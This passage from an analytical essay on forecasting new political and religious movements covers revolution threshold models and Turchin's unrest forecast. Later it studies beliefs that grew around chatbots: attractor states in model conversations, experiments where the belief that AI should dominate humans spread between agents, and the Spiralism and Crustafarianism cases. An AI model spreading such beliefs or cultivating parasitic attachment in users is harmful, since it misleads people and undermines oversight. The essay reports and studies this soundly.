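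Fukuyama has said in his defence that "end" meant the goal towards which history tends, so the failure of particular democracies doesn't refute him. In 2022 he argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's handling of Covid showed how badly strongmen govern. His defence is consistent with his 1989 essay, but it makes the forecast very hard to test. He even suggested at the end of the essay that boredom might restart history, so the return of ideological conflict would fit his account too. A testable forecast would have been something like "by 2040, no more than five countries will have copied the political system of a state that rejects contested elections".

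### Kuran's model of hidden preferences

Even when forecasters can see that people are discontented, they still have to predict when those people will act. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why this is so hard in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. He collected evidence that three great revolutions surprised even the people who had most reason to see them coming. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported disorders but "nothing serious". A CIA study of September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would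 survive.

Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of lying about what they believe. Let *x* be someone's private opinion, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition, and let *S* be the share of the population that they expect to side with the opposition. They join the opposition if

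F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

*F* is the social reward of siding with the opposition, *f* is the social reward of siding with the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. As *S* grows, the opposition can offer its supporters more company and protection, while the government can offer less. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which they switch sides. People who hate the government most tend to have low thresholds, and its sincere supporters have high ones.

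A small change in one person's threshold for joining a protest can have a huge effect. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes the sociologist Mark Granovetter's example of a hundred people, which works just as well with ten. Suppose each of ten people protests if yesterday's crowd was at least as large as their threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0 protests even if nobody did the day before, and someone with a threshold of 9 waits until at least nine people have protested on the same day.

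| Town | Thresholds | Average | Final crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Revolt | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Frustrated | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the calm town, the first person protests alone because everyone else needs a crowd of at least two. Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 2 becomes angry enough to join a single protester after the police arrest their cousin. There are now two protesters, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins the next day, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten are protesting. The town's average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. In the frustrated town, everyone is much more willing to protest, but nobody does because nobody will go first.

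A secret poll of average discontent would therefore rank the frustrated town as the most likely to revolt, even though it is the only one with no protest. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, sums up the model by saying that one spark sputters while an identical one starts a prairie fire. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would need to know each person's threshold, which people may not know themselves until the moment comes.

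A concession can lower the thresholds. In Iran, according to Kuran, the Shah tried to forestall American criticism by giving the press more freedom and opening some military trials, and this let his opponents see how many others shared their views. In Petrograd in February 1917, rumours of a food shortage, a lockout of 20,000 workers and a march for Women's Day happened to bring crowds onto the streets at the same time. The experienced regiments that normally guarded the Tsar were away at the front, and their replacements disintegrated when they met the crowds. Nobody knew that these circumstances, each known to somebody, would together end the dynasty in four days.

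### How surprised were people in 1989?

The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe gave Kuran a new case almost at once. For his follow-up article, *Now out of Never* (1991), he had the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, ask East Germans in February and March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. People tend to exaggerate afterwards how well they foresaw an event, so the true share who expected it may have been smaller.

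*Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the share of West Germans who definitely or probably expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. It was 43% in 1953, 7% in 1983 and 23% in 1989. Reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised hopes by 1989, so people did respond to evidence. But the share expecting reunification was nearly twice as high 37 years before it happened as it was about a year before.

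Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, came closer than most experts. In 1969 he wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which predicted that the country would break up in the first half of the 1980s after a war with China. It broke up in 1991 without such a war. Amalrik saw that an apparently stable superpower was fragile, but anyone who relied on his date would have been unprepared for what happened.

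Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. This is also a forecast about a whole class of events, and the Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 fit it well. The forecast is easy to satisfy, since someone will always be surprised, but Kuran did say that a theory that accurately predicts when revolutions will happen would refute him. The French sociologist François Chazel agrees that too many uncertainties remain, especially about whether a mobilization will start.

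The threshold model may still make revolts look less predictable than they are. In Granovetter's version, people follow their thresholds exactly, but Macy and Evtushenko let them deviate occasionally. Someone might protest when the crowd is still slightly too small to meet their threshold, or stay home when it is large enough. In their simulations, a small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability caused by gaps in the thresholds.

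In the calm town, for example, if each of the nine people at home has a 3% chance of joining the protest on a whim each day, there is a 24% chance that at least one joins on a given day and an 85% chance that at least one joins within a week. One extra protester is enough to bring out the people with thresholds of 2, and the rest can follow. A forecaster could then be fairly sure that a revolt would come soon, but could not name the day. The effect was stronger in larger groups, which suggests that measuring discontent has some value. Real governments, however, arrest the first protesters, and a wave of arrests can raise everyone else's threshold.

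### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin, who fitted a growth curve to early Christianity, made the best-known attempt to forecast a period of unrest. In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, he wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and Western Europe. He pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, rising public debt and a surplus of young people with advanced degrees. He also noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another could be due around 2020.

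Turchin's model multiplies three measures of pressure to get what he calls the Political Stress Indicator:

stress = mass discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state's finances

Mass discontent rises when wages grow more slowly than the economy and when cities have many young people. Competition within the elite rises when more people want high positions than there are positions to fill, and those who miss out may lead a movement against the system. Because the model multiplies the three measures, moderate increases in each produce a large increase in stress. If each measure rises by 50%, stress rises to about 3.4 times its earlier level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

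In a 2020 article in *PLOS ONE*, Turchin and the sociologist Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database that counts anti-government demonstrations, riots and other events reported in newspapers. They found demonstrations and riots had increased sharply after 2010 in the United States, Britain and the other large Western European countries they examined. The counts had mostly been low in the preceding decades, so a forecaster who assumed the recent trend would continue would have expected a quiet decade.

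This forecast was a real success, because Turchin published it beforehand, named the region and the decade, and predicted a change of direction. But it was also fairly easy to get right. "Growing instability" can only be true or false, and someone without a model might have given it a 50% chance. Turchin didn't predict the number of riots or give a probability, and one correct answer on such a question is weak evidence for a theory.

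It is also unclear whether unrest rose for the reasons he gave. Protests increased in many parts of the world in the 2010s, including in countries where wages and universities had changed in quite different ways. The financial crisis of 2008 had begun before he wrote, and smartphones later made protests easier to organize and easier for reporters to notice. If reporters covered a larger share of demonstrations, the database would show an increase in unrest even if there had been none. The fifty-year cycle rests on only three peaks. Turchin and Korotayev were also grading Turchin's own forecast, though anyone with access to the same database can repeat the count.

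Above all, Turchin predicted unrest, not the success of an ideology. The decade's protest movements included the left-wing Occupy movement, Black Lives Matter, Catalan separatism, and the French yellow vests, who first protested against a fuel tax. A reader of the 2010 letter couldn't have told which of these would appear or what they would want. A decade of demonstrations also doesn't necessarily produce a new ideology with lasting followers.

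### Are people who are ripe for one movement ripe for any?

In *The True Believer* (1951), Eric Hoffer, a dockworker who wrote about politics, argued that people who are ripe for a mass movement are usually ripe for any effective one, whatever it teaches. In his view, frustrated people want to escape from lives they consider spoiled, and religious, nationalist and revolutionary causes can all provide that escape. If Hoffer is right, a forecaster can estimate how many people are ready to join a movement without knowing which one they will join.

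Hoffer's favourite examples come from places where several movements were recruiting at once. In Germany before 1933, he wrote, it was often a toss-up whether a restless young man became a Communist or a Nazi. In tsarist Russia, Jewish brothers might choose different causes. Hoffer retells a story about the mother of Chaim Weizmann, later the first president of Israel. One of her sons was a revolutionary and another was a Zionist. She said she would be fine either way, because if the revolutionary was right they would all be happy in Russia, and if the Zionist was right she would go to live in Palestine.

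German elections give Hoffer some support. The Nazis and the Communists together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 52% in July 1932, after the economy had collapsed. Someone who predicted that parties hostile to the republic would gain from a depression would have been right without having to name the parties. Japan after its defeat in 1945 is another example, since many new religions with different doctrines grew among the same population.

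But different kinds of voters moved to the two German parties. The Nazi share of the vote rose by 35 percentage points between 1928 and July 1932, and the Communist share by only 4. In 2008, Gary King and colleagues analysed local results from the period and found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while shopkeepers, small farmers and other people who were poor but still working turned to the Nazis. Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi. Hardship may have made all these people ready for some movement, but their jobs and churches strongly influenced which one they chose. Voting for a party also takes much less commitment than the fanaticism Hoffer was writing about.

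Research on conversion supports a similar compromise. The first American Moonies, whom Lofland and Stark studied, had often been searching for a faith and had tried other churches. That fits Hoffer, but they wanted a religious answer to their problems, and Lofland and Stark thought that others with similar problems would turn to politics or psychiatry instead. Eileen Barker later followed people who attended the Moonies' residential workshops in London. About nine in ten never joined, and most who joined left within two years. If they had been ready for any effective movement, more of them should have joined and stayed.

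Kuran's model offers another explanation of why people switch from one cause to another. Four years before the Iranian revolution, according to Kuran, most politically important Iranians rushed to join the Shah's new party, and many privately resented having to. Some people who later marched against the Shah had prospered under him and stood to lose heavily from rule by clerics. Some of these people were probably just joining whichever side looked strongest. A forecaster who mistakes them for Hoffer's true believers, who pass from one faith to another, will overestimate how many people are looking for something to believe in.

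There is reasonable evidence that the same conditions can help several movements grow, but much weaker evidence that the same individuals would accept any of them. Shared conditions may help explain why successful movements come in waves. Movements that draw on the same recruits can also affect one another, because if a government bans one, its members may join a rival.

### How a forecaster can use the record

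Of the five forecasts by Burckhardt, Bell, Berger, Fukuyama and Turchin, only Berger's and Turchin's said when they should come true, and only Turchin's was right. Two cases can't show whether people are good at forecasting whole classes of movement, and the five are famous, so they aren't a fair sample. A better test would be to choose a set of old magazines before reading them, record every forecast about a kind of movement, and have each one scored by people who don't know who made it.

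The record gives forecasters reason to be wary of going far below the base rate just because no movement looks threatening. Iran looked stable in 1977, and Berger underestimated religions that were already growing outside the places he knew best. A lack of visible candidates today is therefore only a weak reason to lower the 70% estimate for new religions, especially since that estimate includes movements that haven't begun yet.

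When discontent is visible, a forecaster can raise the probability of a revolt within a long period without claiming to know the year. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 60% chance of falling to a popular revolt within twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, the forecaster should put the chance for next year at only about 4.5%, because a 95.5% chance of no revolt each year compounds to a 40% chance of none in twenty years. Five quiet years should lower the estimate only a little. West Germans who gave up on reunification between 1953 and 1983 may have put too much weight on the years in which nothing had happened.

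Forecasters should also avoid classes so wide that predictions about them are uninformative. A reader commenting on Kurzman and Hasnain's *When Forecasts Fail* gave an obvious prediction as an example of successful forecasting, that Israelis and Palestinians will in all likelihood continue to interact. Turchin's forecast was more useful because many people in 2010 expected the opposite, and it would have been even more useful if he had stated how large an increase he expected and how confident he was.

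## Forecasting some features of a movement, tested on beliefs that grew around chatbots

Turchin's 2010 letter could have helped a government prepare for unrest, but not for any particular cause. A feature forecast would add a little more detail, for instance that the largest new movement of the 2040s will treat an AI as a spiritual teacher. The argument that nobody can describe a radically new idea in advance doesn't rule out such a forecast, since much of what a new movement teaches is old.

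A forecaster can look for a movement's likely features by asking which beliefs would spread best under future conditions, much as a biologist might ask what kind of animal would do well on a cold island. If AI models will write much of the new doctrine, the forecaster can also run the models and read what they produce. Beliefs that grew around chatbots in 2025 and 2026 are an early test of both methods.

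### Which beliefs would spread

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, asked what would happen if AI became good at changing people's minds. He expected the tools to improve slowly and people's defences to improve too, so public reasoning would get worse but not massively. Commenters on the post discussed whether the values that won in such a world would resemble the ones people already held.

One commenter thought that the most attractive values after a new technology arrives should resemble the most attractive values just before it, which have already had time to spread. Values are attractive in this sense if they tend to win when values compete for followers. A group that wanted everyone to devote their lives to making paper clips would get nowhere, even with good persuasion tools, because its rivals could use the same tools to promote something more appealing.

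The post's author replied that ideas need time to adapt, as species do. If technology changes people's circumstances faster than ideas can adapt, the belief best suited to today's circumstances may still be obscure, or nobody may have thought of it yet. He thought this might already have happened.

The dispute is about how fast beliefs spread compared with how fast circumstances change. A belief with 1,000 holders that grows by 40% a decade, as Stark supposed Christianity did, takes about 205 years to reach a million. One that doubles every year takes ten. If circumstances change completely every twenty years, the slow belief will be out of date long before it becomes common. Unless beliefs now spread much faster than they used to, a forecast for 2046 should therefore contain mostly familiar themes on either view. Successful ideas will resemble their predecessors if ideas keep up with technology,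 and if they lag behind, a really strange one won't have time to grow.

Another reader suggested that persuasion tools might leave the number of ideologies unchanged but make each one harder to leave, and the author agreed that this was a good point. This is a testable forecast about a feature of a movement. Barker studied people who joined the Moonies after workshops in London, and most of them left within two years. A forecaster could predict that fewer will leave a movement whose members talk to its chatbot every day.

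In 2025 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to a single belief, that AI should succeed humanity and that this would be good. He calls it successionism and argues that it is well suited to spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI while thinking it may end humanity feel uncomfortable about the conflict. A story in which AI is the next stage of cosmic evolution removes that discomfort by making them heroes.

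Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions of the belief. Some users become attached to a chatbot character that claims to be conscious, keep it going, and share it with others. These characters often talk about a partnership between humans and AI or the moral standing of AIs. His argument therefore implies that ideologies popular with AI developers will present the developers' work as good in the long run, and that ideologies spread by chatbots will hold that AIs deserve moral concern.

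Several readers objected. One pointed out that people may reach successionism by thinking seriously about ethics and consciousness, and that the fear of AI could be explained away just as neatly, as the pleasure of knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he meant. Another reader complained that people who study how ideas spread usually want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so don't run experiments.

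A third reader compared the prospect of AI replacing humanity with the prospect of death. Some people decide that death is good because it gives life meaning, while others accept that it is inevitable and stop worrying. The reader expected the second response to be more common with AI. This objection is the most useful one for a forecaster because the reader and Kulveit start from the same discomfort but predict different beliefs. Reasoning about what spreads can narrow the possibilities to a few beliefs that would relieve the discomfort, but not to a single one.

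A survey could test Kulveit's explanation that discomfort about their work leads AI developers to see human extinction as good. If he is right, developers who think extinction is likely should be more inclined to call it good than outsiders who think it equally likely, because the outsiders don't have to justify working on AI. If the two groups answer alike, something else probably explains the belief.

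### What models write when nobody gives them a topic

An attractor is a state or theme towards which repeated retelling or conversation tends, from different starting points. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by having language models pass texts along a chain of fifty retellings. They began with twenty texts written by people. Depending on the chain, every model in it had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, and for each property they fitted a line:

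final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at *I* wherever it started, and the attractor is at its strongest. If *s* is 1, the texts end as far apart as they started. Suppose toxicity runs from 0 to 1, *I* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.1. A text that starts at 0.9 then ends at 0.11, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.03. Retelling does not change a toxicity of *I*/(1 − *s*), which is about 0.022 here.

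Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The models in that experiment are long obsolete, and toxicity and length are not enough to identify an ideology. But if open-ended instructions strengthen attractors, conversations with no set task are the place to look for them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such conversations in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the model. It connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank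 messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. But Claude also reached the attractor state when nobody was looking for it, within fifty turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, including harmful ones.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that different models have different attractors. They had models debate twenty controversial topics for twenty turns, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with another model. When a model debated a copy of itself, the wording and subject of the final messages tended to be typical of that model. A forecaster therefore needs to consider which model people will use.

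Ko and Geiping support this with a score that divides the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own messages. All eight models they scored were above 1, which they take to mean that the regions are separate. But this score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread of both. Two groups with equal spread that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. Better evidence is that some of the conversations ended in similar places when they reran them from different random seeds.

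When different models debated in pairs, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' habits. Ko and Geiping conclude that such conversations are "partially predictable". To use this finding, a forecaster would have to know which models will be popular and which of them will talk to one another.

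Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing whether Anthropic's 2025 observation holds for other models. They had each of seven models hold sixty-message conversations with a copy of itself. Four settled into spiritual bliss within the first half: the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

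A reader of Anthropic's system card who predicted that other companies' models would behave the same way would have been right about three of the five in this sample. That is a good result for such an odd prediction, but the test has weaknesses. A Claude model judged which conversations had reached the blissful stage. Later models may also have learned the pattern from the many online discussions of Claude's behaviour, in which case they aren't independent examples. And one Claude model reached the state while another didn't, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict the result.

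Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave six of the models a survey of beliefs before and after these conversations. Afterwards, several models' answers shifted towards the views that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious, and away from mechanical explanations of the world. If such conversations shape a future doctrine, a forecaster might expect a tolerant, impersonal mysticism with no jealous god and few fixed rules.

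Such a creed would lack the exclusiveness that helped Christianity displace its rivals, because a doctrine that all truths are relative gives nobody a reason to leave another religion. So the doctrines that models write most readily may not win the most followers. A forecaster who reads only model conversations may therefore describe the typical small movement well but the rare large one badly.

### Beliefs passed between AI agents

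An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as writing files and sending messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether a belief can spread from agent to agent if each one that adopts it tries to pass it on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project, and one of them tried to convert the rest. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its notes at the end clearly advocated the belief. In another experiment, an agent talked to a second agent, which later talked to a third, and so on for up to ten steps. Each agent kept only its files between conversations.

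Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to protecting whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents with no task and no defined personality were the most susceptible. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune, and some warned agents talked converted ones out of the belief. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact rates are out of date.

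The beliefs often changed as they travelled. One message began as a call for AI rights, but after several steps only the idea of a chain of minds that treat one another as real remained. Another began by praising America's dominance and ended as a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. In some chains the message spread just as well after losing its original point. An observer who knew how infectious such a message was could have predicted that some message would reach the tenth agent, but would have been wrong to expect it to carry the original belief.

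Many of the messages that spread well were about consciousness, memory and survival, or used words such as "resonance" and "echo". If these themes help a belief to spread, selection would favour them in any future ideology written by AI. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked whether they do by comparing successful messages with untested ones that a model had just written.

| Theme | Fresh messages | Fresh messages, request reworded | Successful messages |
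|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| A coming great unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

The theme of consciousness and persistence was almost as common before selection as after it, so selection can't be the main reason for it. When the researchers removed wording that might have suggested the theme from the request, it appeared in only about half of the new messages. Most of the pattern therefore comes from the tendencies of the model that wrote the messages and from what it had been asked to do. The theme of a coming unity was much rarer among the successful messages, so it may have made messages less likely to succeed.

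The themes seemed to help somewhat. When the researchers rewrote messages without them, the messages spread less well on average, especially if the belief was harmful. But other messages without these themes spread well, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the themes as necessary. Judging only by the beliefs that succeeded is also risky, because someone who saw just the last column of the table would have overestimated how much consciousness helped them spread.

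### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, people began posting on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of these accounts. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Because the rise followed an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, Lopez suspects that the update was the main cause.

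The typical user posted a long manifesto that the chatbot had written about its own awakening. Many users then started websites or discussion groups, and some published short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. The characters wrote constantly about "the Spiral", a symbol of consciousness, unity among AIs, and growth through recursion (a process that feeds on its own results). Many of the characters also called for AI rights. Lopez calls this body of ideas Spiralism.

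Spiralism may not be an ideology in the full sense. Lopez couldn't tell how much the characters shared a doctrine and how much they only wrote about similar things. Some opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did. Lopez also searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the post describes such cases well but can't show how common they were among ChatGPT's users.

The obvious comparison is with the themes in Anthropic's system card, which described a different company's model. The card also came out in May 2025, after the boom had begun, so nobody could have used it to predict Spiralism's start. It could have helped someone guess what the characters would write later, or what the next such belief would be like. The last column of the table covers a later case, Crustafarianism, a lobster religion that appeared among AI agents in January 2026.

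| Theme | Anthropic's system card, May 2025 | Spiralism | Crustafarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | in all 200 conversations counted | central | central |
| Cosmic unity | in most conversations by turn 30 | central | not prominent |
| Spirals | emoji in 16.5% of conversations | main symbol | absent |
| Memory and continuity | a minor theme in talks with users | common | central |
| AI rights | not among the main themes | common | not prominent |
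| A god | almost never | not prominent | a lobster god |

Consciousness is the clearest match. The word appeared about 96 times in the average conversation. Someone who picked out the system card's main themes would have described much of Spiralism's outlook.

The spiral itself would have been hard to pick. It ranked eleventh among the emojis by the share of conversations that contained it, far behind a shooting-star symbol that appeared in 65.5%. The spiral averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 across 200 conversations, but a single conversation accounted for 2,725 of them. The other 199 averaged fewer than two each. Anthropic did print an excerpt from a conversation full of spirals, so a reader could have noticed the symbol, but the counts gave little reason to choose it over the shooting star.

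So the themes were easier to foresee than the emblem that gave Spiralism its name. Consciousness and unity are common themes in New Age religion, so a forecaster who had never seen a chatbot might have guessed them for any new spiritual movement. A forecaster who runs the models would have to do better than that guess to show that running them adds something, for example by predicting recursion or AI rights, which few older spiritual groups mention.

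Spiralism fits the view that new beliefs resemble old ones. Many of its ideas come from existing mysticism, and films and novels had already made the idea of a conscious machine familiar. Lopez also found that an interest in mysticism and pseudoscience was one of the strongest predictors of who became involved, so many followers may already have been close to such beliefs.

### Crustafarianism and the people behind it

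Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. The next day, an account there announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Fortune (2026) reported that the new religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe a theology in which consciousness is a kind of molting, memory survives through backup files, and the deity is a Lobster God called Lorb.

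In a post reproduced by the news site ForkLog, the owner of one agent claimed to have woken up to find that the agent had invented the religion overnight, written its theology, built a website and recruited 43 prophets. If this is true, an AI founded a religion without being asked. But owners of agents had a reason to tell such stories, because the stories attracted a lot of attention.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind this and most of the site's other famous episodes. The software that ran most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent running by itself should post regularly. If its owner keeps intervening, its posts should be irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one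 with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li took a score above 1 as a sign of human influence and a score below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running alone. The account that published Crustafarianism's founding post scored above 1.

Li reports that the share of Moltbook's content about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after the site shut down for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. The drop would make sense if people had been sustaining the topic. Li also thinks the absurd wording of the founding post, with its exact number of seats, looks human-written.

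This evidence is weaker than it first appears. About 55% of the accounts Li could classify scored above 1, so an account picked at random would more likely than not have looked human-influenced. Chance could also explain why none of six viral topics began with a clearly independent agent, a result Li stresses. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators, and since only 15.3% of accounts counted as independent, four accounts picked at random would include none about half the time (0.847^4, or 51%). A joke can also lose popularity in a week without anyone having faked it, and AI models can write absurd announcements with exact numbers in them. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that the human-run agents returned first and in another that the automatic ones did.

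The evidence that people were heavily involved is better for Moltbook as a whole. According to Li, security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and journalists found that anyone could post directly in an agent's name. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests many owners were running their agents by hand. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026, *Let There Be Claws*) think nobody can separate human prompting from the agents' own behaviour from public posts alone.

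A person probably helped to start Crustafarianism, and people certainly helped to publicize it. Even by the owner's account, a person gave the agent access to the site and then publicized the result. It is not known how much of the doctrine the agent wrote unprompted. This limits what the case can show about what AI models tend to write, because the lobster god may reflect the owner's sense of humour or the site's lobster theme more than the model's own habits.

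### Scoring Tabarrok's prediction

In October 2023 the economist Alex Tabarrok predicted in *AI Worship*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that AI would produce new religions. He was responding to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhumanly intelligent. Because Tabarrok described a sequence of steps, his prediction is easier to check than most.

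| Predicted step | Spiralism | Crustafarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that speak for Jesus, Muhammad or Ram come first | no, it began in ordinary chatbot conversations | no, it began on a site for AI agents |
| AIs draw new views from old texts | weakly, through borrowed mysticism | partly, by imitating Genesis |
| AIs defeat human religious authorities in debate | no sign | no sign |
| Many people find the new views closer to God | no sign | no sign |
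| Religions merge and split | loosely, if a mixture of older ideas counts | no clear case |
| Beliefs become weirder and weirder | strange, but no measured trend | strange from the first day |

The apps exist, but they were easy to predict because GitaGPT, which answers questions in the manner of the Hindu god Krishna, and an app called Text With Jesus both came out in 2023, before Tabarrok wrote. He actually predicted that such apps would develop into new religions, and neither Spiralism nor Crustafarianism began that way.

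Crustafarianism gives some support to the idea that new views will come from old texts. Its doctrine mirrors the structure of the first chapter of Genesis, according to The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform*. But Tabarrok meant new readings that believers would take seriously as interpretations of their scripture. Crustafarianism, with its lobster theme, is closer to parody, and no Christian congregation is known to have adopted it.

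The prediction depends mostly on the steps in the middle of the table. In Tabarrok's account, AI religions grow because AIs out-argue priests and imams and win over many existing believers. Nothing like this happened in either case. Spiralism attracted people through long private conversations and emotional attachment, and most of Crustafarianism's apparent members were other AI agents.

The last two steps are too vague to score. Nearly every religion combines older ones or splits from them, and no one has defined how to measure weirdness. Tabarrok also gave no dates or numbers, so the steps that haven't happened may still happen. He deserves some credit for expecting AIs themselves to generate religious ideas, since an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, started an earlier AI church, Way of the Future, because he wanted people to worship a future AI. So far, the evidence supports Tabarrok's main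 prediction better than his account of how it would happen.

### Whether either movement passes a serious threshold

Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in Crustafarianism's community on Moltbook, about 0.1% of the site's 137,485 posts and about 0.2% of its 27,269 agents during the nine days they studied. The community was the most notable of fifty related to religion. Nearly half of all communities on the site died within an hour of being created.

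A much higher figure of 1,061 claimed adherents also circulated, which is about a tenth of one percent of the million required by the question about 2046. But that question counts people who would name the movement when asked about their religion, and these adherents were mostly or entirely software. Moltbook had about 88 agents for every human owner, so if Crustafarianism's adherents were typical, about twelve people owned them.

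The agents also showed little commitment. Price and colleagues found that the median Moltbook account's first and last recorded actions were less than two and a half minutes apart. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the site for ideas that had spread widely by making agents pass them on. They found several attempts, but none was very successful. In their own small version of Moltbook, messages that had spread well in private conversations also failed, partly because other posts drowned them out.

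Spiralism is harder to measure. Its followers were real people, and someone who discusses the Spiral with a chatbot at home may never post about it. Lopez examined hundreds or low thousands of accounts, but the true number of followers could be several times higher. It could conceivably pass the 10,000-person threshold in the Manifold market about AI as a religious authority, if the market's rules counted such loosely connected users as one group. There is no evidence that it came near a million, and many followers might not call Spiralism their religion.

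These cases confirm only a class forecast that was close to certain to come true, that at least one religious or quasi-religious belief would grow up around AI within a few years of 2023. At the founding rates estimated earlier, 1,000 to 2,500 new religions began between Tabarrok's post and the founding of Crustafarianism. If each of 1,000 had an independent 0.5% chance of centring on AI, the chance that at least one would do so was over 99%.

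Both cases fall short of any threshold at which a government or a church would have to act. They don't refute a forecast that AI will help create a mass religion by 2046, since most successful religions were also tiny after a year or two. They are also too few and too poorly measured to show much about how often movements that begin this way grow.

In a better test, forecasters would predict whether, by the end of 2030, at least 10,000 people in a national census or large survey will name as their religion a movement whose main texts were written by an AI. They could also answer separate questions about its features, such as whether those texts say that AIs are conscious or mention a god, and whether members must give up other faiths. To find out whether running the models helps, one group could read a large sample of model conversations before answering, while another worked only from what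 past religions have taught.

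## How much AI persuasion changes the estimate

The estimates for new religions are based on two centuries in which only people did the persuading. They put the chance that at least one religion founded in the next twenty years eventually reaches a million adherents at about 70%, and the chance that one founded after 2019 does so by the end of 2046 at 7% to 41%. Chatbots can now argue for a doctrine too, so a forecaster has to decide how much to raise these estimates.

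To grow from 1,000 members to a million, a movement has to multiply its size by 1,000. If it grows by a fraction *g* in each period, the number of periods this takes is

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

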